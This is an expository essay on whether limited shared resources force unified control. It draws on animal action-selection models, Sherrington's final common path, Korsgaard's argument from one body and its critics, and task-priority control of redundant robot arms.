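# Whether limited shared resources force unified control in agents and minds

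## The question and the terms it needs

Action selection is the problem of settling what an animal, person or robot does next when its internal processes would produce different actions. These processes need the same legs, eyes or mouth and cannot all use them at once. Researchers in animal behaviour have long called the problem "behaviour switching" or "decision-making", and roboticists encountered it again when they built mobile machines with more than one goal. Prescott, Bryson and Seth (2007), in *Modelling natural action selection*, define it as the task of resolving conflicts between competing behavioural alternatives.

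A further, partly philosophical question is whether this scarcity forces the system to be unified. At any moment, a body with one mouth and four legs can carry out only a small fraction of what its nervous system can command. This seems to imply that the body needs a single controller, which in turn seems to imply that whatever controls it is a single agent with a single mind. Both inferences depend on what "unified" and "forces" mean, and those meanings can easily shift during an argument.

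### Three needs and one body

Redgrave, Prescott and Gurney (1999), in *The basal ganglia*, imagine a simplified animal that can feed, drink or escape, but can do only one of these at a time. They use it to introduce the hypothesis that the basal ganglia, a group of structures deep in the vertebrate brain, act as a central switch. The urgency of each behaviour, which they call its salience, depends on conditions outside and inside the animal. Food in view and low energy reserves both raise the salience of feeding. Even a faint sign of a predator should interrupt a meal, so signs of threat need more weight than their physical strength would give them. That weighting is partly inherited and partly learned.

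The animal's mouth and legs are shared resources, meaning things that several processes need but that cannot meet all of their needs at once. A communication channel or a person's working memory can also be a shared resource. An effector, or actuator in engineering, is a part that acts on the world, such as a muscle, a limb or a wheel. An active process places a demand on a resource, and two active demands conflict when no use of the resource would satisfy both. Arbitration is any process, anywhere in the system, that settles which demand gets the resource, with or without a separate arbiter.

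Whether two demands conflict depends on the body and its surroundings as well as on the needs. In *Affording Affordances*, the philosopher David Spurrett (2018) describes a hungry and thirsty creature with food on one side of its head and water on the other. Its needs conflict only because it has one mouth. A juicy fruit would remove the conflict, even though the creature would be just as hungry and thirsty when it found the fruit. Spurrett also gives a human example: people once couldn't send an email while standing in a queue, and now they can.

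To weigh hunger against thirst, an animal seems to need a common currency, a single scale on which the strength of different demands can be compared. Redgrave and colleagues list one among the requirements for a central selection device. Spurrett (2014), in *Philosophers should be interested in 'common currency' claims*, separates two meanings of the phrase. It can mean that an animal's choices fit a single ranking, as judged by an observer, or that the animal contains states that represent values on a single scale and uses them to choose. The first can be true without the second. Spurrett's example is the giant sea slug *Pleurobranchaea*, which eats almost any animal matter it meets, including other slugs' eggs, but does not eat its own eggs while laying them, because a hormone released during laying stops its mouth from moving. This settles a conflict between feeding and reproduction to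 the slug's advantage, though nothing in the slug compares the value of the two. The drawback is that the slug also can't eat other food nearby while it is laying.

The simplest outcome of a competition is winner-take-all, in which the strongest demand gets the whole resource and the rest get none. Redgrave and colleagues favour it because a slight lead then produces a quick and complete decision, and because the losing demands do not distort the resulting movements. Another possible outcome is compromise. A predator stalking two birds, for example, might steer between them in case one flies off. Prescott and colleagues report, however, that when the modeller Crabbe analysed simple situations of this kind, compromise movements usually brought little benefit. If the animal with three needs walks to a point midway between the food and the water, it can neither eat nor drink.

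### Dithering and persistence

Suppose the animal always acts on its greatest need, and its hunger is slightly greater than its thirst. It eats until hunger drops just below thirst, turns to the water and drinks a few mouthfuls until thirst drops just below hunger, then turns back to the food. This switching back and forth between nearly equal needs is called dithering.

Dithering does no harm when switching takes no time. Marshall, Favreau-Peigné and colleagues (2015) note in *Cross inhibition improves activity selection when switching incurs time costs* that always serving the greater need is provably the best strategy in that case. When food and water lie some distance apart, every switch requires a walk that relieves neither need. Dithering can then be prevented by persistence, a bias towards carrying on with the present activity unless the need for another is greater by some margin.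 Engineers call the same property hysteresis. Redgrave and colleagues suggest producing it through positive feedback, which boosts whichever demand is winning.

Marshall and colleagues worked out a version of this in equations. Each need *i* has a deficit *xᵢ* (how much food or water the animal lacks) and a motivation *vᵢ*, and the animal heads for whatever serves the greater motivation. For the first need,

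dv₁/dt = c₁·dx₁/dt + c₂x₁ + c₃v₁ + c₄v₂

with a matching equation for the second. The terms in *x₁* tie the motivation to the deficit. A negative *c₃* makes the motivation decay. The last term links the two needs, and when *c₄* is negative each motivation suppresses the other, which is called cross-inhibition. The model scores the animal at a random moment of interruption by x₁² + x₂², so that one large deficit counts as worse than two moderate ones. Marshall and colleagues varied the travel time and the rate of interruption, each over a tenfold range. In every case the best settings included cross-inhibition, and cross-inhibition stronger than the decay. Under those settings a small difference between the motivations grows, one ends up high and the other low, and the animal stays where it is for longer. The gain is real but moderate: on average the best and worst settings differed by a little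 over 12% in performance. The model also contains no third component that chooses between hunger and thirst. Their effects on each other do all the work.

Real mice also persist. In *Neural landscape diffusion resolves conflicts between needs across time*, Richman, Ticea and colleagues (2023) kept mice short of both food and water, then fixed their heads in front of two spouts within equal reach. After a certain smell, the direction of a mouse's first lick determined whether it got food or water. The mice made long runs of the same choice, then switched suddenly at unpredictable moments. They didn't alternate regularly or satisfy one need before turning to the other. When the two needs were roughly balanced, a mouse repeated its last choice more than 90% of the time, and the last choice predicted the next one better than the current needs did. Since switching spouts took almost no effort,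 the persistence looks more like a standing tendency of the system than a response to the effort of each switch.

The experiment is called Buridan's assay, after an old puzzle about a donkey that wants food and water equally and gets stuck halfway between them. Some simple systems do get stuck this way. Marshall and colleagues had to start their animal with slightly unequal deficits, because equal ones would have left it motionless.

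### The final common path

Conflicts like the one over the mouth arise in every muscle, as the physiologist Charles Sherrington described in the lecture *Interaction Between Reflexes* (1906). A sensory nerve cell is a private path because it carries only signals that arise at its own point on the body. A motor neuron, the last nerve cell before the muscle, is a public path because signals from many sources share it. The skin, the eyes, the inner ear and the other limbs can all influence a leg muscle, but only through the motor neurons that end on it. Sherrington called this shared route the final common path, and argued that reflexes with opposed effects must make "successive and not simultaneous use" of it.

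Sherrington demonstrated this in the monkey's arm. Stimulating a particular nerve root in the neck sometimes bent the elbow and sometimes straightened it, depending partly on which neighbouring root he had stimulated just before. It never made the muscles for both movements contract together, which would have produced an action useless for either purpose. Sherrington also reported that the physiologist Bethe had touched a small jellyfish, *Carmarina*, at two opposite points. Its central stalk moved towards the stronger touch, and when the touches were equal it did not move.

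However, reflexes can share a path without conflicting. Sherrington called reflexes "allied" when they use the same path to the same effect, and these can act together. Two stimuli applied eight centimetres apart on a dog's shoulder, each too weak to produce any response alone, together make the hind leg scratch.

Each muscle has its own set of final common paths, and as Redgrave and colleagues remark, most people can walk and chew gum at the same time. The anatomy establishes a bottleneck at each muscle, but this doesn't imply that the whole animal has one. Much of the dispute over central control is about whether it does.

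### Two claims about scarcity

Two different claims start from these facts. The allocation claim is that competition for a limited resource requires one system-wide allocation of it. Spurrett (2018) calls the problem economic in a strict sense, because it concerns how a creature allocates scarce means (energy, time, the movements its body allows) that have alternative uses. Spurrett (2014) describes a related but much weaker claim, the "final common path" argument, according to which bottlenecks in control make it *more likely* that a unified representation of value helps decide how the body moves.

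The repertoire claim is that a system with many possible behaviours and few bodily means must show unified behaviour. A system's repertoire is the set of behaviours it can produce, and a body's degrees of freedom are the independent ways in which it can move. A door hinge has one degree of freedom, and a human arm has several. The claim starts from the premise that the system has more behaviours in its repertoire than its body has degrees of freedom.

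The imaginary animal shows that these are separate claims. With only three behaviours, it has hardly any surplus, so the repertoire claim barely applies to it, yet its conflict over the mouth is as sharp as possible. If it had ten thousand behaviours and the same body, the surplus would be enormous, but when only one behaviour was active, there would be no competing uses of the body to allocate between.

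### Four meanings of "unified"

Both claims end in unity of some kind, and the word has at least four meanings.

1. One user at a time: no resource serves two conflicting demands at once.
2. Coordinated action, or behavioural unity: the parts of the system act in ways that fit together and serve common ends.
3. A single deciding component, or central selector: one part receives all the competing demands and decides among them.
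4. A single subject of experience. This involves the unity of consciousness, in which all the experiences a subject has at a time belong to one overall experience.

No item on this list implies the next. If drinking controls an animal's mouth while escape controls its legs, each resource has exactly one user, but the animal drags its mouth away from the water it is trying to drink. Redgrave and colleagues make the same point with an animal that walks forwards while looking backwards. They conclude that at least one higher level of control must sort suitable combinations from unsuitable ones.

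That higher level can be spread across several components. Suppose the systems for feeding, drinking and escape each inhibit the other two, and the winner controls both the mouth and the legs. The animal's actions are then coordinated, although no part of it collects the three demands and picks one. This is distributed arbitration, which arises from the competing systems' effects on one another. An animal may "flip" from one pattern of behaviour to another, as Prescott and colleagues put it, without any identifiable switch inside it.

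It is harder to tell how control is organized in a real brain than in a diagram. Richman and colleagues found that about a fifth of the neurons they recorded, in regions from the frontal cortex to the midbrain, carried information about a mouse's next choice before the smell that prompted it. Distributed arbitration would produce this pattern, but so might a single component that made the choice and broadcast it. Ahmadlou, Shirazi and colleagues (2025), in *A subcortical switchboard for perseverative, exploratory and disengaged states*, did identify one small region of the mouse brainstem, the median raphe nucleus, as critical for switching between sticking with a choice, exploring others and giving up.

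Finally, the animal could have a central selector that reads three numbers and opens one of three gates. A few lines of computer code could do this, and nobody would think that code had experiences. If the animal has experiences, having a selector wouldn't settle whether the taste of the water and the sight of the predator belong to one overall experience.

### Three senses of "force"

The strongest sense of "force" is logical necessity, where denying the conclusion would be a contradiction. Only a small part of the present subject is necessary in this sense. By definition, no use of a resource satisfies both sides of a conflict, so in any possible system at most one side is satisfied. This doesn't determine how a system settles the conflict or whether it settles it at all, and *Carmarina* sometimes leaves a conflict unsettled.

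In *Darwin's Dangerous Idea*, the philosopher Daniel Dennett (1995) supplies two useful terms for weaker senses of "force". He borrows "forced move" from chess, where it means the only move that staves off disaster. The rules of chess and the laws of physics allow the player to make other moves, but all of them are ruinous for anyone who wants to stay in the game. Dennett's biological example is metabolism, since anything that is to go on living has to take in energy. A "good trick" is a talent that protects its possessor or greatly improves its chances, though others may manage without it. Eyes, for example, are an obviously good solution for creatures that move about in the light, but plants get along fine without them.

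"Scarcity forces central control" might mean that anything else is inconceivable, that anything else takes too many resources, or only that central control is a good idea. The second reading is imprecise because resource use comes in degrees. If every competitor inhibits every other, *n* competitors need n(n − 1) connections, whereas a central selector needs 2n, one in and one out for each. With three behaviours both designs need six connections, but with ten the first needs 90 and the second 20. Prescott (2007), in *Forced Moves or Good Tricks in Design Space*, suggests that this kind of difference may have made central selection a forced move as vertebrate brains grew. Dennett uses the term more strictly, for moves whose alternatives are "immediately suicidal". He also allows that history can force a move. An early accident may close off options that were once open, so a feature that every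 vertebrate shares may reflect chance events in a common ancestor rather than a need that any such animal would have.

Different kinds of evidence can settle different questions. A single counterexample defeats a claim of logical necessity, and philosophical argument, mathematics or a working robot can provide one. Comparing robots of different designs can also measure the drawbacks of the alternatives. Experiments in which people do two tasks at once can find where a bottleneck lies. Studies of brain circuits and of very different animals show which arrangements evolution has produced, subject to Dennett's warning about history. The fourth meaning of "unified" is the hardest to investigate. Patients whose brain hemispheres surgeons have disconnected, and conjoined twins who share parts of a body, challenge the assumption that one body houses one subject. Theories of consciousness bear on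 this meaning more directly. One example is global workspace theory, in which specialised processes compete to enter a limited-capacity store whose content is sent to all of them. What such theories imply about subjects is only as secure as the theories themselves.

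## The argument from having only one body

Christine Korsgaard used scarcity to argue for the unity of agency in a reply to the philosopher Derek Parfit. Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984) had defended reductionism, the view that a person's existence amounts to the existence of a brain, a body, and a series of connected physical and mental events. On this view, no deeper fact makes someone the same person from one year to the next. In *Personal Identity and the Unity of Agency* (1989), Korsgaard grants this for the sake of argument but replies that people still have practical reasons to regard themselves as single agents.

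She begins with a single moment. Someone reading her article may also be tapping a foot and feeling thirsty, and has loves, plans and vices that aren't showing at all. Why think of all this as one person? Part of her answer is that the person's motives have to share a body. Step by step, it runs:

1. A person has many motives, and some of them conflict.
2. The person has to act.
3. The person has only one body to act with.
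4. If conflicting motives each send their own orders to the body, none of them achieves anything.
5. So the conflicts have to be settled.
6. A person whose conflicts get settled is a unified agent.

To illustrate the fourth step, Korsgaard imagines the two halves of someone's brain disagreeing about what to do. Each half sends its own orders to the limbs, so the two sides of the body try to do different things and neither half gets its way. The halves have to reach a unanimous decision "somehow". Korsgaard concludes that a person is unified at any given time because they must act and have "only one body with which to act".

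This is a form of the allocation claim, not of the repertoire claim.

### Testing the steps

The argument covers only motives that conflict. Korsgaard's reader can read and tap a foot at the same time, so nothing has to choose between the two. Whether two motives conflict also depends on circumstances, as Spurrett's juicy fruit shows. A defender could answer that almost everything a person does competes for time and for the body's location, since no one can be at work and at the beach at once. That is true, but it supports the argument more strongly for choices about how to spend a day than for choices about small movements like tapping a foot.

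The claim that a person has to act is a claim of practical necessity, which Korsgaard says "can be overwhelming". In Dennett's terms, settling conflicts is a forced move for anything that has to get around and feed itself. It isn't logically necessary, since the jellyfish *Carmarina* leaves a conflict unsettled. In a note, Korsgaard mentions a split-brain patient, whose hemispheres surgeons had disconnected. One of his hands tried to push his wife away while the other reached out to hug her. His case shows that a body can start two incompatible actions at once, even if it can't complete both.

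The word "somehow" matters more, because none of the six steps specifies a method. Korsgaard herself allows that the strongest desire may simply win. In the model by Marshall and colleagues, hunger and thirst suppress each other, and the whole animal still walks to the food or the water. If that is enough for the last step, a "unified agent" is a system whose actions are coordinated. If the last step requires a single deciding component, it doesn't follow from the other five.

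A single body is also less essential than it looks. Korsgaard treats the human body as the basic unit of action only "given the technology we have now". The philosopher Thomas Nagel imagined a "series-person", whose society replicates him in new matter every year after the age of thirty. Korsgaard would count him as one person, because he could still carry out plans and keep up friendships. Groups that need to act as a unit, such as corporations, also form themselves into persons of a sort. The number of agents therefore depends on what has to act together, and bodies matter because their parts nearly always have to act together.

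### The standpoint of the person who deliberates

The other part of Korsgaard's answer is how choosing looks to the person choosing. When you deliberate between two desires, it is "as if there were something over and above all your desires" that picks one of them for a reason. The strength of a desire may be one such reason, but treating it as a reason is different from waiting to see which desire is stronger. To choose in this way, a person has to identify with some principle of choice, and Korsgaard holds that this identification is what unifies the person.

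The "as if" matters because Korsgaard denies that deliberation requires a separate entity inside the person. Following Kant, she distinguishes the theoretical standpoint, from which people explain and predict actions, from the practical standpoint, from which they choose them. The unity belongs to the practical standpoint, so no neuroscientific finding could refute it, but for the same reason it can't be used to determine whether the brain contains a central selector. The argument also no longer depends on scarcity at this point, since a deliberator with two bodies would still have to take the practical standpoint, and a sea slug presumably doesn't take it despite having only one mouth.

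Garnett (2011), in *Practical Reason and the Unity of Agency*, doubts that identifying with a principle can unify an agent. His target is Korsgaard's later book *Self-Constitution* (2009), but the objection applies to the earlier paper too. Garnett points out that a person can step back from a principle, just as she can from a desire, and see it as one more force inside her. She can then do the same with the higher principle by which she judges it, and so on. Korsgaard's answer is that the regress stops at principles that are part of what acting is. Garnett replies that she can't rely on this while she is still trying to prove it. He adds that in practice people stop reflecting and act when circumstances press. In an example he borrows from Harry Frankfurt, a mother concludes that she has most reason to give up her child for adoption, then can't bring herself to do it. She acts on a desire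 and against her own conclusion, and Garnett sees no reason to deny that she is an agent. Thompson, in *Body as unity of action*, makes the related complaint that the main failing of Korsgaard's theory, in which reason unifies a person's inclinations, is its intellectualism.

### Unity over time

Korsgaard doesn't think that having one lasting body is enough to make someone one agent over time, because the same body could house a series of agents, each unified for a moment. She thinks the kinds of things people choose to do join them together. Careers, friendships and even healthy habits make sense only for someone who will still be there later. "You are one continuing person because you have one life to lead," she writes. If a succession of agents did occupy one body, each would need the others' cooperation. But she finds even this picture misleading, because every choice reaches some way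 into the future, so nobody can give clear content to the idea of a merely present self. In *The Unity and disunity of agency*, Kennett and Matthews (2003) use "unity of agency thesis" for the claim that effective agency needs unity of purpose both at a time and over time.

To extend the argument over time, Korsgaard explicitly adds the premise that people want long-term plans and relationships. The six steps did not include this premise. Without such wants, a creature's lasting body would not be enough to force unified control over time.

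Korsgaard compares a unified person to a state. Parfit had compared a person to a nation, which is nothing more than its citizens living together in certain ways on its territory. Korsgaard says a nation can make itself into a state by adopting procedures for resolving conflicts and making decisions. A state is more definite than a nation, though it isn't an extra entity. She argues that people who share a territory have an "imperative need" to form a state, and that the psychological functions that share a body have an even greater need to become a unified person.

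The comparison with states is helpful partly because they are unified in some ways and divided in others. Garnett observes that republican constitutions deliberately separate powers, and that this kind of disunity doesn't make them defective. He accuses Korsgaard of moving between a thin sense of unity, in which an agent has some principle of choice, and a richer sense, in which the principle holds the agent together well. An argument that agents need thin unity doesn't show that they need the richer kind.

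Garnett's best illustration is her own example of a badly unified agent, a student called Jeremy. Jeremy sits down to study, goes out for some air, stops to look for a book and meets a friend, who takes him to a bar. The noise gives him a headache and he goes home, having done no studying, found no book and drunk no beer. He dithers like the hungry and thirsty animal. Garnett agrees that the evening was frustrating, but asks in what sense Jeremy is disunified, since he follows one principle throughout, to act on his strongest desire. A virtuous person with a good reason for each change of plan could have had the same evening. Garnett suggests that unity may be good for an agent to have, as agility is, without being part of what makes something an agent. That seems right about Jeremy, who still controls his one body even though he uses it badly.

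Millgram (2013), in *Segmented Agency*, argues against the ideal of lifelong unity. His main target is Michael Bratman, who holds that long-term policies about what counts as a reason keep an agent unified, but he says in a note that the argument also applies to rival theories built on "constitutions". Humans, Millgram argues, are serial hyperspecializers. They learn the standards of one niche, such as academic philosophy, live by them for years, and may then have to move to another niche where those standards are useless. His example is a German-Jewish professor in the 1930s whose policies include trusting his doctoral supervisor, ignoring outlandish rumours and keeping politics out of career decisions. To survive, he has to drop all of these policies. They give him no reason to do so, and he couldn't have prepared a policy for events he found unimaginable. Yet if he drops them and flees,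 he is thinking for himself, perhaps more than he ever has. Millgram concludes that a human life normally comes in segments, each with its own organizing policies, and that no overarching plan joins them.

Korsgaard's 1989 paper offers a partial reply, since it allows a person to change drastically and remain the same person as long as the change is the person's own doing. Millgram's challenge is to explain what makes the change the professor's own doing once he has lost the principles he used to identify with. Millgram's segments mostly follow one another, so they are evidence against unity over time but provide little evidence against unity at a moment. Still, they show that one body can last through several ways of organizing a life, a possibility that Korsgaard needed long-term plans to rule out.

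*The Mind as an Operating System* (2026), a conference poster, argues that coherent agency requires governance rather than unity. A computer's operating system schedules programs, controls their access to resources and resolves their conflicts, but doesn't do their work. In the same way, it says, the self regulates subsystems such as those for emotion, vigilance and the enforcement of norms, and the feeling of being a continuous "I" is a product of successful regulation. Korsgaard's state is also a system of governance, so the two views are closer than the poster's attack on unity suggests. The poster adds an account of failure: a set of habits installed by parents or culture can take over the governing position and produce a life that is coherent and feels authentic but isn't the person's own. It predicts that brain and behavioural measurements will sort people by type of governance better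 than by psychiatric diagnosis, but it reports no data. The analogy doesn't show that limited shared resources force unified control, because it assumes that the brain has something like a scheduler. Operating systems have schedulers because engineers put them there, and whether brains have anything similar still has to be investigated.

### From one agent to one consciousness

Korsgaard expects many readers to feel that she has left out what matters most, the sense that a person's experiences all occur in one lit-up place. She answers that consciousness is a feature of activities such as looking, remembering and moving voluntarily, not a place. An animal stalks its prey consciously without observing itself doing it. On her view, the unity of consciousness is the ability to coordinate such activities, and what people experience as unity is "nothing more than the lack of any perceived difficulty"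 in coordinating them. Since functions that share a body have to work together, she concludes that the unity of consciousness is one form of the unity of agency, and that people's "embodied nature" forces it on them.

Korsgaard supports this with a point about communication. When one half of a divided brain turns the neck to look at something, the other half feels the tug and looks too. This coordination requires the halves to communicate, but not to have a common subject. After all, she says, two different people can communicate, and for the purposes of a given activity they can "become a single agent".

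That remark counts against the conclusion she wants. Suppose two people are carrying a piano downstairs. One has a sore shoulder, the other hears a stair creak, and neither has both experiences. They are a single agent for the purpose of moving the piano, but they are still two subjects. Unity of agency could also leave two subjects inside one head. The argument shows only that functions sharing a body would have a permanent need to cooperate. The comparison with a state supports the same objection, since citizens who form a state don't begin to share their sensations.

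Korsgaard would probably answer that this objection again relies on the picture of consciousness as a lit-up place. On her account, having one consciousness is just having well-integrated activities, so no hidden fact could turn well-integrated functions into two subjects. The piano movers differ from a single person because they integrate a few activities for a few minutes, whereas the functions in one body integrate nearly everything for life.

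This answer is consistent, but it makes the difference between one consciousness and two a matter of degree, and it secures the inference largely by definition. If "unity of consciousness" means coordination, then a body that needs coordination needs unity of consciousness. That leaves open whether the soreness and the creak belong to one overall experience, which is what most people were asking. The "lack of any perceived difficulty" doesn't answer this question, since two practised piano movers perceive no difficulty either. Korsgaard leaves room for the question in a note, where she allows that the human animal is the subject of experiences in the sense of being immediately conscious of them, while the person has them in a different sense, as the agent in whose activities they figure.

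Connecting coordination with experience requires something else. One candidate is global workspace theory, which Murray Shanahan uses to argue from embodiment to a unified consciousness.

### What makes experiences belong together

Philosophers call experiences co-conscious when they belong together in one consciousness, as seeing a face and hearing one's own voice do for someone who is talking. Hurley (1994), in *Unity and Objectivity*, argues that the content of experiences can't fully determine which ones are co-conscious. Experiences with contradictory contents, such as an awareness of a single point of light as red and an awareness of it as green, must be separate. But experiences with consistent contents can also belong to separate consciousnesses, as they do when two people look at different things. Adding "I" or a name to the contents doesn't help, because two people can each think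 "I am thinking", and two women called Susan Hurley might each believe that she is the only one. Each addition is "just more content", and the same question arises about it. Something outside the contents must therefore help determine which experiences are co-conscious, and Hurley's candidates include persons, bodies, locations and brains.

A natural objection is that consciousness itself settles the matter, since either there is an experience of the face and the voice together or there isn't. Hurley replies with an imaginary split-brain patient. One hemisphere sees a 6 on the left and the other sees a 7 on the right. No experience includes both digits, yet each hemisphere has access to the fact that the number on the right is higher. Let *p* be the experience of the 6, *q* the experience of the 7, *r* the awareness of which number is higher, and C the relation of being co-conscious. One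 description of the patient is

C(p, r) and C(r, q), but not C(p, q).

In one description, a single awareness *r* is co-conscious with both digits, although the digits aren't co-conscious with each other, so the patient's consciousness is only partly unified. In the other, there are two copies of *r*, one accompanying each digit, and therefore two separate consciousnesses that are each fully unified. The patient couldn't tell by introspection which description was correct, and their answers fit both. Hurley concludes that if there is a fact about which is correct, it must be an objective fact of some other kind.

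Hurley doesn't think that anatomy alone can determine whether there is one consciousness or two. People born without a corpus callosum, the main bundle of fibres between the hemispheres, pass almost all the tests of unity that patients with a severed one fail. Hurley imagines someone born without it who has always linked the hemispheres by outside means, such as movements of the head. She suggests that these movements could support a single consciousness in this person, whereas in a patient whose corpus callosum had recently been cut, they might only carry information between two. She favours criteria that are functional in a broad sense, concerning what the connections do, but admits that they "remain to be specified". This is a difficulty for Korsgaard's example of the tug on the neck, because if Hurley is right, such a tug is compatible with either one consciousness or two.

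Lockwood (1994), in *Issues of Unity and Objectivity*, rejects functional criteria and argues that the physical basis of unity should lie wherever the physical basis of consciousness lies. If consciousness depends only on the workings of the brain, then so does its unity, and signals that pass through the outside world can't produce it. Otherwise, he says, conjoined twins joined very close to the head should be able to achieve at least partly unified consciousness by signalling to each other from birth. Lockwood finds this absurd, though he concedes that someone else might accept it. He isn't sure that partial unity makes sense at all, despite having defended it in print. He came to the idea by imagining having his own corpus callosum cut one fibre at a time. If there is one consciousness at the start and two at the end, there ought to be an intermediate state, but he has no clear conception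 of what being in it would be like.

The thought experiment about twins tests intuitions more than it proves anything, and a functionalist has no reason to share Lockwood's. But it makes little difference to the argument from one body whether Lockwood or Hurley is right. Lockwood holds that unity depends on what happens inside the brain, and the body's need for coordinated movement does not directly affect that. Hurley holds that integration can produce unity only if it is the right kind, and functions that share a body may not be integrated in that way.

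Hurley does argue that what people perceive depends partly on what they are trying to do. For example, when a person whose eye muscles are paralysed tries to look right, the whole scene seems to jump to the right, although the pattern of light on the eye hasn't moved. *Hurley's Transcendental Enactivism* attributes a stronger view to her book *Consciousness in Action* (1998), that perception is impossible without agency. Even if this is right, it doesn't follow that everything acting through one body perceives as one subject.

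### From behaviour to experience

Bayne (2010) argues in *How to Evaluate the Unity Thesis* that nobody can infer the structure of a creature's consciousness directly from its behaviour. The inference requires bridging principles, which link facts about consciousness to facts about what the creature can think and do. Bayne accepts one such principle for the presence of consciousness. When a lioness tracks a gazelle, her intentional action is good evidence that she is conscious of it, but it is not, by itself, evidence of how her experiences fit together.

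Bayne examines two principles about unified experiences. The first is that, other things being equal, a person should be able to combine their contents. For example, someone who knows the word "cobweb" and has unified experiences of "cob" and "web" at the same time should be able to recognize the whole word. The second is that, other things being equal, the same systems in the mind should be able to use both experiences, so that a person who can report one can also report the other.

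Other things are often not equal. A creature may lack the concepts it needs to combine two experiences, or may be too drowsy to do so. Two experiences together may be too complex for a system that could handle either alone. Testing a subject may even change what the subject is conscious of. Bayne describes a patient who tended to ignore the left side of space. When he bisected lines with his right hand, he veered to the right, as if unaware of their left halves. With his left hand, he showed no such bias. Bayne prefers the explanation that using the left hand activated the right hemisphere and so changed what the patient was conscious of.

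Healthy people can also give conflicting signs. In experiments by Anthony Marcel, subjects had to blink, press a button and say "yes" at the same time whenever they saw a brief light. Their responses often disagreed, even though each subject had one body and a single simple task. A subject might press the button but fail to say "yes" on the same trial, often without noticing the inconsistency. Bayne doesn't infer that these people had several consciousnesses. The responses may have drawn on information that wasn't conscious, or preparing one response may have affected the others.

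Bayne also warns against assuming that a unified consciousness needs a unified control system. On the imperial model, everything conscious enters one central store that is available to all the systems that control behaviour. On the federal model, different kinds of experience guide behaviour through separate circuits. Pain drives the avoidance of damage, for instance, and hunger drives feeding. Bayne suspects that human consciousness is at least partly federal, and argues that it could still be unified. He says that assuming otherwise repeats Descartes' mistake of placing the seat of the soul in the pineal gland because it was the only undivided organ in the brain. On this view, unity of consciousness doesn't require a central selector, and the argument from one body wouldn't reach its conclusion even if it did establish one.

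Bayne's principles also don't support Korsgaard's inference. Both predict that unified experiences will be integrated, so one can argue from a failure of integration to a lack of unity, with the exceptions just mentioned. Korsgaard infers unity from integration, which requires the converse principle, and that doesn't follow from Bayne's. A case such as the piano movers is enough to show that coordination doesn't logically guarantee a single subject, but conceptual argument can't determine which bridging principles are true of human brains, or what mechanism a brain uses to settle its conflicts.

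Coordinated behaviour might still be *evidence* of a single consciousness. How strong that evidence is depends on a comparison:

odds of one subject after seeing coordination = odds before × P(coordination | one subject) / P(coordination | several subjects)

If Korsgaard is right that sharing a body forces its occupants to cooperate, however many there are, then coordination is almost certain whether the body has one subject or several. Observing coordination therefore hardly changes the odds between the two, and it changes them less the more strongly the body forces unified behaviour. Better evidence has to come from situations in which the body leaves its parts free to respond separately.

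## When demands on a body or a channel conflict

Almost anything that moves has more behaviours than degrees of freedom, which is the premise of the repertoire claim. A motorised door has one degree of freedom, yet it can open, close, slam or creep. The two numbers measure different things, so it means little that one exceeds the other. Robot engineers make a more useful comparison, between the number of independent movements a body can make and the number its current tasks use.

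### From joint speeds to task speeds

Motors turn a robot arm's joints, but the task usually concerns the hand. Suppose the arm has *n* joints and the task concerns *m* quantities, such as the hand's height and tilt. In any given posture,

ẋ = J q̇

Here q̇ lists the *n* joint speeds and ẋ lists the *m* task speeds. J, the Jacobian, is a matrix with *m* rows and *n* columns. Each entry is the rate at which one task quantity changes when one joint turns at unit speed. The entries change as the arm moves, so the equation describes one posture at a time.

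When *n* is greater than *m*, many sets of joint speeds produce the same task speeds. Any two of these sets differ by a motion for which J q̇ = 0, which moves the joints without disturbing the task. All such motions form the null space of the task. If the rows of J are independent, the null space has *n* − *m* dimensions, which is the arm's spare freedom.

The spare freedom depends on the task as well as the arm. *The Twist Decomposition of Serial Robots Under Lower-Mobility Tasks* (2026) illustrates this with arms that move in a plane, where the hand has three speeds, two for its position and one for its rotation. An arm with two joints can't produce every combination of these speeds, while an arm with four can and has one degree of freedom to spare. An arm with three joints has none to spare if the task sets all three speeds, but it has one if the hand only has to reach a point and can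 face any direction.

### Fitting in a second task

Nakamura, Hanafusa and Yoshikawa (1987), in *Task-Priority Based Redundancy Control of Robot Manipulators*, proposed dividing a robot's work into subtasks in order of priority, and performing the lower ones with whatever freedom the higher ones leave over. For two tasks, *Improving Redundancy Availability* (2020) gives a formula that amounts to

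q̇ = J₁⁺ẋ₁ + N₁(J₂N₁)⁺(ẋ₂ − J₂J₁⁺ẋ₁), where N₁ = I − J₁⁺J₁

J₁⁺, the pseudoinverse of J₁, converts the speeds that the first task requires into the smallest joint speeds that produce them. N₁ removes from any joint motion the part that would disturb the first task. The last bracket is the speed that the second task still requires after accounting for the joint motion used for the first.

A simple robot illustrates the formula. A trolley runs along a rail and carries a telescopic arm that points along the same rail, so the hand's speed is the trolley's speed plus the speed at which the arm extends. The first task is to move the hand forwards at 0.2 metres per second, and the second is to keep the trolley still. For the first task alone, J₁⁺ splits the speed equally, with 0.1 from the trolley and 0.1 from the arm. The filter allows only adjustments that change the two speeds by equal and opposite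 amounts, so the controller takes 0.1 away from the trolley and adds it to the arm. The trolley then stands still while the arm extends at 0.2, and the robot performs both tasks.

No degrees of freedom are left for a third task, keeping the arm's length fixed. If the trolley stayed still and the arm were rigid, the hand couldn't move. In general, two compatible tasks of dimensions *m₁* and *m₂* leave *n* − *m₁* − *m₂* degrees of freedom. *Advancing Frontiers of Path Integral Theory for Stochastic Optimal Control* (2025) points out that once none are left, adding lower-priority tasks is useless, because the filter reduces their contribution to zero.

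Still, the third task would have caused no conflict if its target had been to extend the arm at 0.2, because the arm was already doing that. Active tasks therefore conflict exactly when no single set of joint speeds satisfies all their equations. A shortcut is to count: if the tasks set more quantities than the arm has joints, some combinations of targets are impossible. But tasks can conflict even when the arm has enough joints, because no number of joints lets it meet two tasks that require the same hand to move in opposite directions.

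### The seven-joint arm

The human arm has seven degrees of freedom: three at the shoulder, one at the elbow and three at the wrist. Many robot arms also have seven, one for each joint. Fixing the hand in space takes six numbers, three for its position and three for its orientation, so one degree of freedom is left over. With the palm held still and flat on a table, for example, the elbow can swing along an arc around the line from shoulder to wrist. *Redundancy parameterization and inverse kinematics of 7-DOF revolute manipulators* (Elias and Wen, 2023) analyses what a seven-joint robot arm can do with this extra degree of freedom.

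A second task can set the elbow's place on that arc. Elias and Wen combined the hand and elbow tasks in one seven-by-seven matrix. In most postures, each combination of hand speeds and elbow speed is then produced by exactly one set of joint speeds, so no freedom is left (7 − 6 − 1 = 0). A further independent task, such as turning one of the shoulder joints at a given speed, is possible only if the first two tasks already produce that speed.

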